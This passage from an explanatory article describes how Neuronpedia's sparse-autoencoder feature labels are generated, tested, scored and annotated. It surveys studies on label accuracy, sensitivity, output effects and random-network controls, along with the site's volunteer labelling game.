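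Lin and colleagues also had to change the labelling prompt and the dashboard. The existing prompts produced descriptions such as "snippets of code", which is true of everything the model reads. A prompt written for Python produced "for loop and its iterable" instead. An ordinary dashboard shows only the highest activations, because SAE features are never negative. The units in this model are neurons, whose negative activations also carry meaning, so the dashboard needed a second column. One neuron is most positive on the keyword "for" and most negative on the built-in function "sorted", and a standard page would have shown only the first. Lin and colleagues gave no measurements of the improvement and warned that the release was not fully validated.

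### Testing a feature on new text

Saved examples show only how a feature behaved on the sample. To check a guess about a feature, a reader can type a sentence into a box on its page, and Neuronpedia runs the model and shows how strongly the feature fires on each token. According to the documentation, readers can test every feature this way, though EleutherAI's release is an exception.

*SAE Features* uses the example of a feature labelled "Measurement". A useful test of this label would include sentences with measurements that look unlike the feature's top examples, such as "a pinch of salt", and sentences that share the examples' vocabulary without measuring anything, such as "a man of some measure". If the feature fires on "pinch" but not on "measure", the result supports the label.

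Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, ran a much larger test on one of Chanin's SAEs. SAEs often fail to learn a feature that fires on every word with a given first letter, because the general feature tends not to fire on words that have their own feature. A "starts with z" feature might miss "zebra", for example. Researchers call this feature absorption. Chanin's are Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption by adding training losses for reconstructions that use only the first part of the feature list. Lin found a feature that seemed to fire on words beginning with z, then used Neuronpedia's API to test it on 427 such words from an English Scrabble list. It fired on all of them.

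That is strong evidence that the feature doesn't miss z-words. But Lin reported no matching test with words that begin with other letters, so the result doesn't show that the feature fires only on z-words. A feature that fired on every rare word could also have passed. Lin also said that this one success did not solve absorption in general.

### Two ways to search

Neuronpedia's search by label finds features whose labels are close in meaning to a query. It is fast and can cover many SAEs at once, but it finds a feature only if that feature has a good label. Search by prompt runs a text through the model and returns the features that fire on it, including those with no label or a wrong one. It requires live access to the model, and its results depend on the chosen text.

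Neuronpedia searched Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs for the features with the highest activations on a sentence about Dickens, then for those that fired most on the words "Great Expectations" in the same sentence. The top result of the second search was a feature that fires on "Great". A search like the first, which ranks by highest activation, favours features with large values anywhere in the text, and these may be unrelated to the word of interest.

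A newer version of the search ranks features separately for each token and lets users filter them by density. When Lin searched a text about the Magna Carta, the most frequent result was a feature for "historical references", which fired on 14 tokens. The density filter removes features that fire almost everywhere and would otherwise crowd out the rest. Lin had to loosen it for the z-word search, because a feature for a whole letter fires far more often than one for "zebra". The tool searches only one SAE at a time, so tracing a concept through several layers takes several searches.

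The two methods work best together. A researcher can search labels for candidate features, run a prompt to see which of them fire, and then look at the other features that fired, some of which will have poor labels.

### Steering and the API

Steering changes what the model does, unlike search and live tests. The user picks a feature and a strength, and Neuronpedia shifts the model's activations along the feature's direction as the model generates text. In the simplest version, steering feature i with strength s replaces the activation x with x + s d_i, where d_i is the feature's direction. A negative strength pushes the model away from that direction. According to Neuronpedia's home page, users can also set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the seed for the random choices. Using the same seed makes steered and unsteered answers easier to compare.

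Steering and live testing check different parts of a label. A live test shows whether a feature fires on text about searching, while steering shows whether the feature makes the model write about searching. The Llama feature above is a reason not to assume that a feature that does one also does the other. Steering also includes the effects of later layers, which the list of promoted tokens leaves out.

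Programs can also access almost everything on the site. Adding "/api/feature/" after the site's name in a feature's address returns the contents of the page as structured data. Users can also steer with vectors they have uploaded through Neuronpedia's Python library. Large models have tighter limits. In November 2025, Neuronpedia accepted up to four prompts of 256 tokens in each batch request for Llama 3.3 70B, so testing 1,000 short prompts would take 250 requests.

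### Why the same feature can give different numbers

Two researchers can test the same feature on the same sentence and get different activations if they run the language model with different software. Dumas (2025) describes the trade-off between two common libraries. TransformerLens reimplements each model, which gives every model the same layout but introduces small numerical differences from the original. NNsight runs the original Hugging Face code, so its numbers are exact, but the names of hook points vary from model to model. Dumas wrote *nnterp* to give NNsight hook-point names that are the same across models.

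A small difference in pre-activation can determine whether a feature activates when the value is near the threshold. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 2. If one program computes a pre-activation of 2.01 and another computes 1.99, a difference of about 1%, the feature has an activation of 2.01 in the first program and zero in the second.

Numerical precision can cause such differences even when the code is correct. The README's example runs the language model in bfloat16, a format that saves memory by storing numbers far less precisely than float32. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so large entries in an activation are rounded heavily. Running the same model in float32 will give slightly different activations.

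Confusing hook points is a worse mistake, because the results can look normal. Every point in a model's residual stream gives a list of numbers of the same length, so an SAE will accept activations from the wrong layer without an error and return values that mean very little. In its instructions for cross-layer transcoders, which work across several layers, *SAEDashboard* warns that the hook name in a model's configuration will usually differ from the TransformerLens name, and the user has to find the right one.

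The configuration box can also be confusing, because for the "max" feature it lists the architecture as "jumprelu" but the activation function as "relu". A programmer who followed the second entry would leave out the thresholds, and the feature would fire weakly on many tokens where it should be inactive.

Neuronpedia released interp-engine in August 2026 to address these problems. It has 34 standard hook points with the same names in every architecture, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, so researchers don't have to translate them when they change models. Lin and his team checked its outputs for more than 50 models against other interpretability engines and Hugging Face's library. They found several incorrect outputs in other engines and helped to fix them, so some of the disagreements between programs were bugs. The announcement doesn't name those engines or give the size of the errors, so it is hard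 to know which published results they might affect.

The change of engine also means that numbers on the same page can come from different engines. SAEDashboard's standard example loads the model through TransformerLens, while live tests now run on interp-engine. A reader can check whether this matters for a given feature by pasting one of its top examples into the test box and comparing the activations. The reader needs to paste the whole prompt, not just the snippet, because an activation depends on all the text before the token, and leaving out the first sentence can change it more than switching engines would.

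## How labels are written, scored and shown to be wrong

The example passages on a feature's page are also the main evidence for its label. In automated interpretability, or auto-interp, a language model called the explainer reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. Volunteers write some labels.

### From examples to a label

EleutherAI's labelling software, Delphi, is open source. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe how it works:

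1. Run the language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text, and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens on which it fires. Put double angle brackets around the firing tokens, and list their activations after the passage.
3. Ask the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for a short description of the pattern. The prompt tells it not to list several possible answers.
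4. Save the last line of its reply as the label.

The prompt includes a few solved examples. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the solution is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

The explainer is given only passages on which the feature fires. It has no direct evidence of where the feature stops firing, so it can easily write a label that is too broad. It also can't detect a pattern that depends on text outside the 32 tokens. Paulo and colleagues expected poor labels for features like that and left those features for future work.

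The choice of passages can greatly affect how well a label scores. For one feature, the passages with the strongest activations led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, which scored 0.80 and 0.74 on two tests described below. A sample from the whole range of activations also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the resulting label scored 0.95 and 0.93. But for another feature, the strongest passages gave a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89 on both tests, while the broad sample gave a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 and 0.54.

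Sampling passages from across a feature's activation range gave labels better scores on average, partly because the tests also draw passages from the whole range. Using a more expensive explainer mattered less. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as Llama's, and both did about as well as a person's. But the human comparison in EleutherAI's July 2024 post on an early version of the software used only 35 features, all labelled by one researcher.

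### Neuronpedia's labelling methods

Neuronpedia's older method, oai_token-act-pair, comes from OpenAI's 2023 work, which used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2. The explainer receives a list of tokens, one per line, with the activation beside each. Lin adapted the code for newer models and longer contexts.

The same method can give quite different labels with different explainer models. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page lists three labels for feature 3553 of 6-res-jb, an SAE for Google's Gemma 2B. GPT-4o mini wrote "statements or discussions related to economic agreements or negotiations", GPT-4o wrote "names of places or locations", and GPT-4 Turbo gave a longer description of places and proper nouns. The excerpt beside all three is from a citation of the journal *Science of the Total Environment* and doesn't clearly fit any of them. For feature 5461 of the same SAE, GPT-4 Turbo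 and GPT-4o both gave labels about small and medium-sized businesses. The pattern was easy to see in that case because the excerpt is about "small and medium enterprises in China".

In June 2025 Neuronpedia added a method called np_max-act-logits. As Lin (2025) explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, the explainer now also sees the tokens that the feature promotes most, and a list of the tokens that come immediately after its strongest activations. If those next tokens share a pattern, the label takes the form "say" plus the pattern. The prompt also gives examples of padding to avoid, such as "tokens related to". Lin compared the two methods on three transcoder features from Gemma 2 2B:

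| Feature | Older method | np_max-act-logits |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, 5943 | A mix of locations, political words and code | "cities" |
| Layer 20, 14110 | "citation numbers" | "say 8" |
| Layer 21, 11060 | 23 words, partly inaccurate | "sounds" |

The label "cities" came from the promoted tokens, which were all names of cities. The label "say 8" came from the next tokens, which were all "8".

The label "say 8" needs more evidence than the label "cities", because the tokens that feature 14110 promotes are unrelated to the number 8. Five more layers follow layer 20, so the feature may still lead the model to write "8" indirectly. Or it may only fire in places where an 8 happens to come next. Steering the feature and counting the eights in the output would help show which explanation is right.

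Lin warned that the new method may miss subtle patterns in longer texts, because the explainer often works from lists of tokens without their full context. Lin had not yet found an example of this. Neuronpedia used the method for layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma 2 2B transcoders and has since added another method, the General Explainer.

### Four ways to score a label

A label score measures how well a label predicts what the feature does. The table compares four scores and gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates of what it costs to test each label on 100 passages. The first three estimates are for scoring with Llama 70B.

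| Score | The task | What it rewards | What it can miss | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A model reads the label and predicts the activation on every token | Finding the right tokens and their strengths | Labels that are too broad | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | A model reads the label and decides which whole passages make the feature fire | Finding the right kind of passage | Which token in the passage matters | $588 |
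| Fuzzing | A model reads the label and decides whether the marked tokens are the right ones | Finding the right kind of token | Which contexts matter | $676 |
| Embedding | A small model measures how similar the label is to each passage | A shared topic | Patterns in grammar or single words | About $50 |

The simulation score, OpenAI's original method, is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Researchers usually apply it only to passages on which the feature fires. For the embedding score, a program ranks passages by their similarity to the label and computes the AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

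Scoring labels costs much more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million features at $200 and the cost of detection scores for them at $5,880. At those 2024 prices, labelling the 64 million features of Gemma Scope 2 would cost about $13,000, and running detection on them would cost about $376,000. People building a catalogue on a small budget can therefore afford to label every feature much more easily than they can afford to test every label well.

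### A detection score by hand

In detection, the scorer gets a label and five shuffled passages at a time, and marks each passage 1 if it judges that the feature fires there and 0 if not. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scorer's accuracy on passages where the feature fires and its accuracy on passages where it doesn't.

EleutherAI uses the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". One label for it, "the word 'stop'", is too broad. Another, "'stop' after 'don't'", is too narrow. Here are eight invented sentences, with the answers a careful scorer would give for each label:

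| Sentence | Does the feature fire? | Broad label | Narrow label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop now. | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| They don't stop for lunch. | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The rain won't stop. | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| He won't stop singing. | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| The bus stop is closed. | No | 1 | 0 |
| She bought two lemons. | No | 0 | 0 |
| The meeting starts at nine. | No | 0 | 0 |
| Snow fell overnight. | No | 0 | 0 |

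With the broad label, the scorer accepts all 4 firing sentences and rejects 3 of the 4 silent ones, for a score of (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875. With the narrow label, it accepts 2 of the 4 firing sentences and rejects all 4 silent ones, for a score of (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75.

If we replace the bus stop sentence with another sentence that doesn't contain "stop", the broad label gets a perfect score of 1, although it is still wrong. If all four silent sentences used "stop" in some other way, the broad label's score would fall to 0.5, no better than guessing, while the narrow label's would stay at 0.75. The choice of silent sentences alone can therefore reverse the ranking of the two labels.

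This is a serious problem in practice because most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text. Randomly chosen passages where a feature doesn't fire therefore rarely come close to what its label describes. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages can't show whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in a certain context.

### What typical scores mean

For an SAE with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. Random labels scored 0.51 on both. A scorer using a typical label therefore does much better than one using a random label, but is still wrong about a quarter of the time. The middle half of the detection scores ran from 0.63 to 0.85. Smaller scoring models give lower scores, so scores from two catalogues are comparable only if the same model did the scoring.

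The four scores often disagree. Over 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection and 0.28 for embedding. Some of the disagreements are informative:

- "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the right verbs when they were marked, but nearly every passage contains a verb like that.
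- A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could recognise a web address but not predict which part of it the feature fires on.
- A label about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation and 0.43 on embedding. The feature fires on words such as "plus", which appear in passages on any topic.

Paulo and colleagues tested which score best matches human judgement by having people rate 81 labels against about 700 passages. The four-point scale runs from a label unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59) and embedding (0.32). The ratings are a weak check on whether labels are too broad, because a person could give the broad "stop" label the top rating on every passage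 where the feature fires.

### Searching for counterexamples

A better test uses passages that closely resemble those that activate the feature but don't activate it themselves. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for such sentences by similarity and use them to try to prove labels wrong. They argue that existing labels tend to be too broad and to leave out features' additional meanings. They propose writing a label as several separate components and revising it over repeated rounds in a branching search. Both changes improved the labels in their experiments.

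A follow-up, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea to a more ambitious label, "reasoning". Researchers sometimes look for reasoning features by comparing activations on text with and without reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues inserted a few tokens associated with such features into other text, and 45% to 90% of the features fired. A feature that fires because someone has added "therefore" to a recipe probably responds to the word rather than to reasoning, which would make the label wrong.

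AI agents can also do some of this testing. The appendix of *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) includes the prompt for an agent that runs code, proposes hypotheses about a feature of Gemma 2 2B, refines them and ranks the results. A careful reader does something close to this with the test box on a Neuronpedia page. The agent needs several rounds per feature, so it suits a shortlist better than a whole catalogue. In 2024, EleutherAI similarly suggested cheap labels for every feature and agents for those that need a closer look.

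### Text that should make a feature fire

A label can also be wrong because the feature doesn't fire on some of the text the label describes. Someone who relies on a "harmful requests" feature wants it to fire on all harmful requests, but its top examples can't show which requests it misses.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on text similar to passages that activate it. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 short passages on which the feature fires, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many made the feature fire. They left the label out of the prompt so that a bad label couldn't make a good feature look insensitive. In early trials, including the label made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, which they attributed to labels that were too general or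 imprecise.

In a test of an SAE with about a million features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, most features did well. But of the 1,347 features with an auto-interp score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

To check whether GPT-4.1 mini had written poor imitations, annotators compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of genuine passages, and rated only one failed passage "unrelated". Rewriting the label would not help much in these cases, because if people can't tell the passages that activate a feature from those that don't, no short description will separate them either.

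The 82 features are about 6% of those with high scores, but that rate may not hold for the whole dictionary, because the researchers kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. They left out features that fired too rarely or stopped firing when the examples were shortened. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. So the widest dictionaries, which seem to offer the most specific labels, also have the features that most often fail to fire on matching text.

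EleutherAI has also looked for ways to judge a feature separately from its label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* adapts existing scores to work without a label.

### Labels that miss a feature's effect

All the tests so far concern the text that makes a feature fire. A label can pass them and still mislead anyone who wants to steer the model, as the "search" feature's label could.

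*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether a label describes what activates a feature and whether it describes the feature's effect on the model's output. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature and with two randomly chosen ones, then asked GPT-4o mini which of the three sets of text matched the label, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

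One study compared labels written from top activations with labels written from the tokens a feature promotes. Many of the top-activation labels came from Neuronpedia, so the results apply to labels that people were already using. Top-activation labels did better on the input test, and promoted-token labels did better on the output test, often by wide margins of up to 15 to 30 points. Labels based on both kinds of evidence did best overall. For Gemma 2, they improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

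One of their features fires mainly on text about business and competition, and promotes words about war. Neither pattern is a good label alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma Scope features. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 the output label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. The sample included only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among Neuronpedia's labels as a whole.

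This supports np_max-act-logits better than Lin's three examples do, because that method also combines top activations with promoted tokens. It conflicts slightly with EleutherAI's 2024 finding that giving the explainer extra information, such as promoted tokens, did not significantly improve scores. But EleutherAI's detection and fuzzing scores measure only how well a label predicts when a feature fires, so correctly describing the feature's effect would raise them little.

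Paulo and colleagues found a similar split with a fifth score, which measures how well a label predicts the effect of steering. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher steering scores. Steering with one of these features makes Gemma 2 9B write words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

Output labels depend on the model's vocabulary, so they work badly for features that are hard to put into words, such as one that tracks a token's position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also call their output test fairly noisy.

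They used output labels to study features that Neuronpedia listed as never firing. In a sample of 1,850, they activated 62% of the residual stream features and 9% of the MLP features. This confirms that a feature can have "no known activations" because the sample text contained nothing that activates it. It is weaker evidence that the labels are accurate, because 73% of the successes came from a two-token prompt made up of the start-of-text marker and one token from the feature's list. Only 12% came from sentences that Gemini had written to fit the label.

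### Reading a feature from the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses no example text or explainer. Liu and Deng object that top activations show where a feature fires, not what changes in the model's computation when it does. They use the list of tokens the feature promotes, and multiply its encoder vector by the embedding matrix to see which tokens activate it.

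Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top tokens belong together. It must pass three tests: its top ten tokens have similar spellings, their embeddings point in similar directions, and the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. When they tested the tokens that features promote, an average of 24% of features per layer passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none passed in the first layers and more than half did in the last. Early features in that model passed when Liu and Deng tested the tokens that activate them instead.

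To check that this reflects real effects, Liu and Deng removed 100 semantic features per layer while the model ran. They paired each with a non-semantic feature of matching size that fired at the same token. Removing the semantic feature changed its top token's score more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

The result shows that many of Gemma's features have no simple reading as a group of tokens, but not that the other three quarters have false labels. A feature for sarcasm, for example, could be real without promoting ten words with similar spellings. Some features may work mainly by changing which tokens later attention layers attend to, and a label written from example text would be unlikely to mention that. Liu and Deng also set each cut-off at the median for one layer about two thirds of the way through the model, so a stricter or looser choice would give a different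 share.

### Good scores for features of random networks

If a high label score means that an SAE has found something the model learned, SAEs trained on an untrained model should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers in several ways, trained SAEs on the randomized models, and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each SAE.

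In the largest model tested, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in one-layer models, so the two can be told apart in some models.

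A possible explanation, suggested by the example features, is that even a random network treats the same word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. For example, one feature of an untrained Pythia model fires on "papers". Its label correctly mentions the word, but it can't describe anything the model learned, because the model was never trained.

Other labels in the same collection are wrong. A feature of a randomised model fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The explainer had to produce a label, and it gave "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", although none of those examples is about authority.

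Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features covered a wider range of tokens in later layers, and some of the wide-ranging ones still had high scores, while features in the random models mostly fired on one or a few tokens. The researchers do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features. As a rough check, readers of a catalogue can treat a good score as better evidence of something learned when the feature fires on many different words than when it fires on one.

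*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar problem when the language model is normal but part of the SAE is random. In one version, the decoder vectors stay fixed at random values while the rest of the SAE trains. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. That difference is far too small to show that learning the decoder vectors made the labels more meaningful. Scoring can still identify pure noise, since Paulo and colleagues found that a completely untrained SAE got only 0.54 on detection.

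Benchmarks for whole SAEs have related problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures, neither of which scores labels. The other measures also varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers had assumed.

### Natural language autoencoders as labellers

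Natural language autoencoders offer a different way to write labels. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into English text, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. The accuracy of the reconstruction measures how much information the text preserved.

In May 2026 Lin and Chanin reported that the verbaliser sometimes wrote a reasonable label when Decode gave it a feature's vector in place of an activation. For one feature of Gemma 3 27B, its label was similar to the one Gemini 2.5 Flash had written from examples. The verbaliser is cheaper to run than a frontier model, and nobody has to decide which examples to show it or how to word a prompt.

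Lin and Chanin recommend taking all this with "a massive block of salt". They don't know why the method works when it does, and have asked for someone to test it properly. One good reason for doubt is that the verbaliser was trained on whole activations, which usually combine many features, so a single feature's vector may be quite unlike anything in its training data.

Neuronpedia also offers three ways to score an ordinary label with these models:

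- **nla_reconstructor** turns the label into an activation and compares it with the feature's vector. The scores were almost always very bad. Lin and Chanin suspect a conceptual error.
- **nla_verbalizer** compares the meaning of the label with the verbaliser's own description of the feature. They say it works "okay".
- **nla_verbalizer_last** uses only the last paragraph of that description, and works slightly better. It relies on the habit of two particular verbalisers of describing the token itself in their third paragraph, so it may fail with others.

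The last two scores measure agreement between two descriptions. If both models make the same mistake, the label gets a high score, and the test never checks whether the feature fires on matching text. These scores could help find labels worth a second look, but they can't replace detection or a live test.

### Labels from a fixed vocabulary

An explainer can write anything, which is why three of them could give one feature three different labels. Biologists can instead take labels from the large databases they already maintain of named processes and the genes involved in each.

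Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used five of these databases to label the features of Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity. For each feature, a program takes the 20 genes with the highest average activation and checks whether any named process is overrepresented among them.

Suppose a process involves 200 of 20,000 genes. A random set of 20 genes would contain 0.2 of them on average, and the chance of finding five or more is about 1.3 in a million. If a feature's top 20 genes include five of the 200, the process is a good candidate for its label. Because the program checks many combinations of features and processes, some will match by luck. Kendiukhov therefore applied a correction that aims to keep false matches to about 5% of those reported.

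One Geneformer feature has CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK among its top genes, and its label is the G2/M stage of the cell cycle, when a cell prepares to divide. Of Geneformer's 82,525 active features, 52% have at least one label, as do 31% of scGPT's 24,527.

Anyone with the same data and the same edition of the databases should get the same labels, and the matches have a known error rate. The method can also leave a feature unlabelled, whereas Heap's explainer produced a label even for "Stark". But the method can't describe anything missing from the databases. A feature without a label may be meaningless, or it may represent a process that biologists haven't named. Labels can also be ambiguous, because a labelled Geneformer feature has about eight matches on average and a reader has to choose between them. Language has no equally complete list of concepts to draw on. The closest attempt so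 far is VASAE, which names each feature after a vocabulary token and so can only produce names one token long.

A label from a fixed vocabulary can still describe when a feature fires without describing what it does. Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-labelled Geneformer features one at a time. The median feature affected predictions for the genes in its label 2.36 times as much as for other genes, so many of the labels give some information about the feature's effect. The results were much weaker for regulation, in which proteins called transcription factors switch particular genes on or off. Kendiukhov compared the features with experiments that suppressed 48 transcription factors in real cells, and only three produced a feature response specific to their known target genes. Training the SAE on cells from more tissues raised the number to five. A feature labelled with a transcription factor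 is therefore more likely to reflect which genes tend to be active together than which gene controls the others.

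## What people add: explanations, votes, lists and comments

People can also add to a feature's page. An annotation is anything a person attaches to a feature, or to one of its labels, after the page exists. Neuronpedia offers five kinds:

| Annotation | What a user can record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rival label | Another description, listed beside the existing ones | Why the others are wrong |
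| Vote | Support for one label | The reason, and how sure the voter is |
| Comment | Anything, in free text | A fixed form that programs could count or sort |
| List | That several features belong together | Whether anyone has tested the grouping |
| Star | A private bookmark | Anything for other readers |

The "New Auto-Interp" button is a borderline case. A user chooses only the method and the model, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the model writes another label, so the label is better treated as a machine label.

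Lists are the most useful of these for research. According to Neuronpedia's *Lists & Embed Lists*, a list can combine features from different SAEs and language models, and each feature can have its own description. A researcher can therefore explain what a feature does in one task without changing its label, and someone else can describe it differently in another list. Users can also comment on a whole list. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the post that presented the site as a research tool, mentions that Joseph Bloom had already used lists extensively in a write-up.

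### Disagreement, doubt and several meanings

Neuron 2077 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small has four labels on Neuronpedia. Users uploaded three of them: "Pronouns relating an artist or creator to their work", "pronouns" and "Crediting artists when talking about their work". The fourth, generated by GPT-4 Turbo, is about numerical values and quantities. The three user labels roughly match one another but not the GPT-4 Turbo label. None of the four has a score and nobody has commented, so readers can't tell what evidence supports them.

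Users vote for a label without giving a reason. In 2023 they could not vote against one. Chris Leong suggested downvotes, and Lin called that a good idea in *All of Johnny Lin's Comments + Replies*, but the documentation still mentions only votes for labels. Similar labels can also split the vote, which worried Lin at the time. If two users vote for "banana", two for "bananas" and three for "cherry", "cherry" wins, although four of the seven voters thought the neuron was about bananas.

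Doubts about a label are harder to record. In the 2023 game, a player who thought no label fitted could only skip the neuron, but a skip might equally have meant that the player was bored. Lin agreed that it would be useful to know when a neuron had too many meanings, and Neel Nanda proposed a "this is a mess" button. The current documentation describes no such button, so users have to put their doubts in a comment.

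Adele Lopez suggested labelling a feature that has several meanings by separating them with a vertical bar. Lin thought the word "or" would be enough, but saw that a label with four or five meanings would get unwieldy, and that users could resubmit it with the meanings reordered. Some users separated meanings in their own way. One label on Neuronpedia for feature 2832, from an OpenAI SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, is a numbered list: first the pronouns "her, your, our, their", then "the". The structured labels that Ma and colleagues proposed in 2025 separate meanings in a similar way.

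### How the game worked

Neuronpedia's main experiment with human labels was the game it ran from 2023 until early 2024. The hope, as Lin later explained, was to collect scored human labels and use them to fine-tune models that could explain neurons accurately. A round went like this:

1. The game showed the player one neuron and the passages that activated it most. The first "campaign" covered layer 6 of GPT-2 small.
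2. The player also saw any existing labels, such as the one by GPT-4, and could vote for one, skip the neuron or write a new label.
3. The site gave the new label a simulation score, based on the neuron's top passages.

Later versions had pixel-art characters, leaderboards and a shop. Players could also check other people's labels in "Dig Mode", which earned them "Bones" to spend on colourful hats. Lin hoped to turn these checks into an alternative score, but had not connected them to the labelling mode when version 1.0 was ready for release.

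Each automatic score cost about $0.24, which Lin at first paid with his own money. At that price, scoring 10,000 labels would cost $2,400, nearly all of the early $2,500 grant from Manifund. Lin limited players to three new labels a day, and later to ten.

Lin says players eventually submitted over 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. A Manifund update from around the start of 2024 reports about 20,000 labels and 10,000 checks. The larger label count may include machine-written labels, since only the smaller one is described as user-submitted.

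Lin closed the game because he thought it served only one part of one research question and he wanted the site to help a wider range of researchers, not because the players' labels were bad.

### Did the players beat GPT-4?

Beating GPT-4 about half the time is what we would expect if the players were only as good as GPT-4, since luck would then decide which of them scored higher.

The choice of neurons probably favoured the players, because although Neuronpedia chose the layer, players chose which neurons to label. They had the most reason to write a new label where the existing one looked wrong. One early player's first neuron had a machine label about personal emotions that didn't fit at all, though the player found it hard to think of a better one.

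However, the total includes labels by beginners and careless players, and a catalogue needs only one good label per neuron. If four players labelled a neuron and one of them beat GPT-4, the neuron's page gained a better label even though the other three lost. The published figures don't show how often this happened.

Lin acknowledged a flaw in the score when he presented version 1.0. If a neuron's top passages contain "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best label is "cat with a color before it", but "the word 'cat'" would often score higher.

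For example, suppose the neuron fires with strength 10 on "cat" in "the blue cat sat" and doesn't fire on the other three words. With the broad label, the scoring model predicts 10 on "cat" and 0 elsewhere, a correlation of 1. With the correct label, it might also predict 5 on "blue", which lowers the correlation to 0.87. Now add "the cat sat down", on which the neuron doesn't fire. The broad label's score over both sentences falls to 0.65, because the scoring model wrongly predicts 10 on the second "cat". The correct label scores 0.88. The game scored labels on top-activating text, where sentences like the second one are rare.

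Players saw their scores, so they could learn that short, literal labels scored well. For neuron 1 in layer 6, a user's label on Neuronpedia is "the words 'Age', 'one' and 'a'". A list like that helps a scoring model find the right tokens without explaining what they have in common. The page has no scores, so we can't check whether this label scored well. Literal labels may still have been accurate. One keen player told the others that many of the neurons responded to specific keywords, and that the machine labels were too vague.

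A player's label may also have been scored on different passages from the GPT-4 label it was compared with. Lin explained on Manifund that the site did not recalculate old scores when someone found a passage that activated a neuron more strongly.

The game is decent evidence that volunteers could match GPT-4's 2023 labels on this particular score, but weak evidence that their labels were better. It doesn't show how people would compare with current models. A fairer test would assign neurons at random, hide the existing labels and score everyone on text that includes near misses. The scoring data would also need checking for structural shortcuts, which *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) discusses in the data used to evaluate machine labels.

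### How much of the labelling is human today

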